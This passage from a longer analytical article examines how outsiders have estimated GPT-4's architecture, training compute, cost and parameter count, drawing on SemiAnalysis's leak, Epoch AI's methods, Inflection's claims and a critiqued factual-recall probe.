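Patel and Wong opened their article by saying that OpenAI was hiding the architecture "because what they've built is replicable", not because of any existential risk to humanity. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to have models at least as capable "in the near term".

SemiAnalysis was right that Google, Anthropic and Meta would match GPT-4. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with 90.0 per cent on MMLU, though it scored only 83.7 when tested the same way as GPT-4, which had scored 86.4. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 86.8 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, and Meta followed with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Other companies SemiAnalysis had named did less well. Inflection said in March 2024 that its new model came close to GPT-4, but within two weeks Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff.

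Much of what these companies needed was already public. IntuitionLabs traces the modern mixture of experts to a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues. In 2020, Google researchers described GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters and 2,048 experts. Patel wrote in January 2023 that companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had used NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to present all the techniques in his article.

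Still, the leaked design could have saved a rival expensive experiments by showing which choices had worked at this scale. Researchers had got better results with 64 to 128 experts, for example, but OpenAI reportedly settled for 16 because larger numbers could make training less stable and the model worse at some tasks.

Meta did not need that knowledge. Llama 3.1 is dense, and Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the compute reported for GPT-4. Meta could afford to make up for a less efficient design with more compute, so secrecy about the architecture can't have been much of an obstacle. Patel and Wong seem to have thought so too, since they considered OpenAI's most lasting advantages to be its users, its engineers and its lead on future models.

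The leak also left out much of what a competitor would want to know. Peleg says that OpenAI trained on the text twice and the code four times, but not how it chose or filtered the data. He lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and RefinedWeb at 5 trillion tokens each. The RefinedWeb entry is almost certainly wrong, because RefinedWeb is a filtered version of Common Crawl that an institute in Abu Dhabi published in June 2023, ten months after GPT-4 reportedly finished training. His guesses about the rest of the data include pirated books and a hand-made collection of college textbooks. The tweets contain little about the training method beyond batch sizes and the division of work among the chips, and almost nothing about how OpenAI used human feedback.

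Patel and Wong's explanation fits Sutskever's emphasis on competition, but it does not rule out the safety motive they dismissed. If OpenAI believed that GPT-4 or its successors could be dangerous, the ease of copying them would also have been a safety reason to withhold the details.

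## Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and size inferred from factual recall

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, almost the same as the 2.15 × 10²⁵ that SemiAnalysis reported. Unlike SemiAnalysis, Epoch explains how it gets its figures, so we can judge how strongly the agreement supports them.

Epoch AI chooses its method based on what is known about a model. If the developer has published a compute figure, Epoch uses it. Otherwise, it counts the operations if possible and uses the hardware formula if not. For the most secretive developers, it either puts plausible ranges into the hardware formula or estimates compute from the model's test scores.

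For GPT-4, Epoch AI used the hardware formula with rough inputs from secondhand reports. Its documentation does not name the reports, but they very likely include SemiAnalysis's. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), published by Epoch AI, gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, the same range as SemiAnalysis. With SemiAnalysis's figure of 25,000 chips and a training time of 95 days, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies a utilisation of 33 per cent, which is also within SemiAnalysis's range. If Epoch AI started from the same leak, its agreement with SemiAnalysis is not evidence that the leak was right.

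Lee also uses the estimate as a unit, calculating that a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Readers could easily mistake the estimate for a measured quantity.

### How uncertain the figure is

Each entry in Epoch AI's database has a confidence label, which corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry. Taken literally, the label implies that GPT-4's training compute was between roughly 7 × 10²³ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is only about twice GPT-3's compute, while the high end would have taken 25,000 A100s more than five years at 50 per cent utilisation.

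The range may be wider than Epoch AI's uncertainty about the compute, because each entry gets a single label that reflects the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. But Epoch AI mentions only the compute when it explains GPT-4's label. On a separate list of very large models, Epoch AI rates GPT-4's compute "Low-precision", a grade between "High-precision" and "Speculative".

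Little of the uncertainty comes from the arithmetic. With 20,000 to 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the formula gives between 1.5 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten only if the reports were badly wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI can reliably estimate that risk.

### Estimating compute from test scores

Benchmark imputation estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, without relying on leaks. Epoch AI collects scores on many tests, both for the models in question and for others whose compute is known. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using the models of known compute. Scores rise slowly at first, then steeply, and level off near full marks. Epoch AI then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. For example, if a model scored 70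 and the curve reaches 70 at 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate is 10²⁵ FLOP. Each test gives a different estimate, so Epoch AI takes the median.

Using the curve to estimate compute from a score is unreliable when the score is near the maximum. If the odds of a right answer rise in proportion to compute, going from 50 to 55 per cent takes 1.2 times the compute, but going from 90 to 95 per cent takes 2.1 times. A small chance variation in a high score can therefore change the estimate a lot.

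The curves can also overestimate a model's training compute, because better data and methods let developers reach the same score with fewer operations. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not impute compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do a lot of extra computing when they answer.

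To test the method, Epoch AI left out one model of known compute at a time and estimated it from the others. These are some of the results:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

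Across all the models, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The large overestimate for DeepSeek-V2 is to be expected, since its developers designed it to be economical. The method would probably underestimate GPT-4's compute, because GPT-4 is older than Llama 3 and presumably gained less performance from each operation.

Epoch AI's compute estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus provides an indirect check on the GPT-4 estimate. Epoch imputed Opus's training compute from test scores, which it did not do for GPT-4, and got 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch writes in its note on the model that the compute is known to be similar to GPT-4's, but doesn't explain how this is known. If the claim is true, the test scores support the GPT-4 estimate to within about a factor of two, independently of the leaked hardware figures.

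Imputation seems to have given too low a figure for GPT-4.5, the larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025. The estimate from its scores was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. For a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the company had trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the low ends of these ranges give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, already above the imputed figure, and the high ends give 7 × 10²⁶. Middling values give about four times the imputed figure. Epoch AI said it had better evidence about the cluster and the training time than about the FLOP.

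Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) considers it "very likely" that GPT-5 used less, but treats the exact numbers as uncertain. It also estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Imputation can hardly distinguish models that close in compute.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025, so it has no figures for 2026 models. For several of the later entries, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no number and says only that the compute was probably above 10²⁵ FLOP.

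### Inflection's 40 per cent

The start-up Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. It had earlier reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 used the same amount, GPT-4 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI instead used its own GPT-4 estimate to work out Inflection-2.5's training compute. Forty per cent of that estimate is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Inflection-2 had used. Since Inflection-2.5 was clearly the better model, Epoch AI assumed that it had taken at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

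Inflection knew its own compute but, as a competitor of OpenAI's, had no obvious way of knowing GPT-4's. Someone at OpenAI or Microsoft may have told it. More simply, it could have divided its own figure by SemiAnalysis's, which had been circulating for eight months. It also had a reason to prefer a high figure for GPT-4, since that made its own model look more efficient. Unless Inflection had an inside source, its percentage is based on the leak and isn't independent evidence.

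### What the training cost

The published costs of GPT-4 differ by a factor of twenty, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $40 million | The value that the hardware lost during the final run, plus energy |
| About $80 million | The final run at cloud rental prices, if GPT-4 follows the average ratio |
| More than $100 million | Altman's reported figure, with no breakdown |
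| $800 million | Buying all the hardware |

Three of these come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford researchers. For the $40 million, they assumed that chips lose 28 per cent of their value in a year as better ones appear, so a 95-day run would use up about 8 per cent of the hardware's value at the start of the run. That would be $67 million for $800 million of new hardware, but A100s had been on sale for some time before the run and had already lost part of their value.

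Across the models Cottier and colleagues studied, using cloud prices gave figures about twice as high on average. They expect this method to overstate the cost, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. SemiAnalysis's figure of $63 million, which assumes a dollar per chip-hour, falls between the two estimates for GPT-4.

Altman reportedly said at the MIT event in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That is about what one would expect if he meant the whole project, since the $40 million estimate covers only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring a project's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, which would raise the $40 million to between $48 million and $160 million. Pay and equity for research staff add to this, and made up 29 to 49 per cent of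 the total cost in the four projects they examined closely, including GPT-4.

However, it is a poor check on the compute because we don't know what he included. The other figures can't be used to check the compute because they are based on estimates of the hardware.

### Why a factor of two matters in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Outsiders who want to check whether a developer has complied must rely on estimates of the model's training compute.

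Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is only 2.1 times the threshold. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-4 was really below the threshold would be 36 per cent with the range for a Speculative entry, and still 13 per cent with the range for a Confident one. Yet when Epoch AI searched for other models above the threshold, it counted GPT-4 among those "known" to exceed it and used GPT-4's scores to help decide which models to examine.

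The list has 33 models above the threshold, and Epoch AI names 22 more that it thinks are below it but cannot rule out. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One of them, Inflection-2.5, would have fallen below the threshold if Epoch AI had simply multiplied its GPT-4 estimate by 40 per cent.

### Inferring size from obscure facts

None of this gives GPT-4's parameter count, which Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to estimate by testing how many obscure facts the model knows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li argues that developers can train a small model to reason as well as an older, larger one, but that facts take up space. A model can't work out when a small town in Maine was founded, so it has to store the date. Experiments by other researchers suggest that models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter,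 so the more such facts a model knows, the more parameters it must have.

Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions and sorted them into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The first tier includes a question asking for the capital of Norway. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the reference models could answer, such as which river the Bolshaya Khopa flows into. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

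Li then compared the scores of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, with their known sizes. The best-fitting line is:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points to the score. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than active parameters did, explaining 67 per cent of the variation compared with 41 per cent. The test therefore complements the argument from reading speed, which depends on active parameters.

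GPT-4 scored 68.6 per cent. Turning the formula round gives its size:

log₁₀(parameters in billions) = (0.686 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159 = 2.79

That is about 620 billion parameters. The 90 per cent prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 either way, so from about 0.2 to 2 trillion. In terms of scores, this allows a difference of about 8 points from the line. The sizes that people have suggested for GPT-4 compare as follows:

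| Suggested size | Score expected from the line | Within 8 points of 68.6? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 175 billion (the same as GPT-3) | 59.9% | No, narrowly |
| 250 billion (a dense model that fits the reading-speed test) | 62.3% | Yes |
| 1 trillion (Semafor) | 71.9% | Yes |
| 1.8 trillion (SemiAnalysis) | 76.0% | Yes, narrowly |
| 100 trillion (Feldman) | 103.7%, which is impossible | No |

The test rules out the early rumour of 100 trillion parameters, but it can't distinguish between Semafor's figure and SemiAnalysis's. More importantly, it doesn't rule out the dense 250-billion-parameter model that would also have explained GPT-4's speed. GPT-4's score is slightly closer to the score expected from that model than to the one expected from the leaked design.

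In the full results, Li lists GPT-4's size as "1.8T" and its design as a mixture of experts. This entry doesn't confirm the reported size, because it repeats that figure without a source and the column for the test's own prediction is blank. Li marks open models as outliers if the prediction is less than half the true size. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, it would be an outlier too, since the prediction of 620 billion is about a third of that.

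Li identifies the tested version only as "gpt-4". OpenAI updated GPT-4 after its release, so Li may not have tested the March 2023 model. GPT-4 Turbo, which Li tested separately, scored 72.2 per cent, equivalent to about 1 trillion parameters. Later tuning can also make a model decline questions it could have answered correctly, which makes it look smaller than it is.

### How scoring changed the answers

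Li's first version attracted attention for its estimate that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. First, about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several people or places shared a name. Second, Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which pushed small models that guessed a lot below zero on the hard tiers. Li wrote that these negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to model size, so that a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

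When Sturb and LawrenceC corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. They took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, not as a better estimate. Li agreed that the test "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" and said that an AI agent had helped produce the whole project in about four days.

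The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers, so scores can't be negative. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters. Li also shows that raising the penalty from zero to two points increases the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, because the model often declines to answer. The estimate for GPT-4.1, which usually guesses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

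The estimate of GPT-4's size has been steadier. Li's original scoring gave 666 billion parameters, and the line fitted only to mixture-of-experts models gives about 610 billion. The estimate is steadier partly because GPT-4's score lies well within the range of the open models, whereas GPT-5.5's is above all of them. Li also found that open models of a given size knew no more facts in 2026 than in 2023, and Sturb and LawrenceC could not overturn that result. This makes it more reasonable to estimate GPT-4's size from a line fitted mostly to newer models.

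A steady estimate can still be wrong, and the line's errors on open models show by how much. GPT-4 scores almost the same as DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and which the line puts at 642 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is the open model closest to GPT-4's leaked size. The line puts it at 2.2 trillion when it reasons before answering, but at only 181 billion when it does not.
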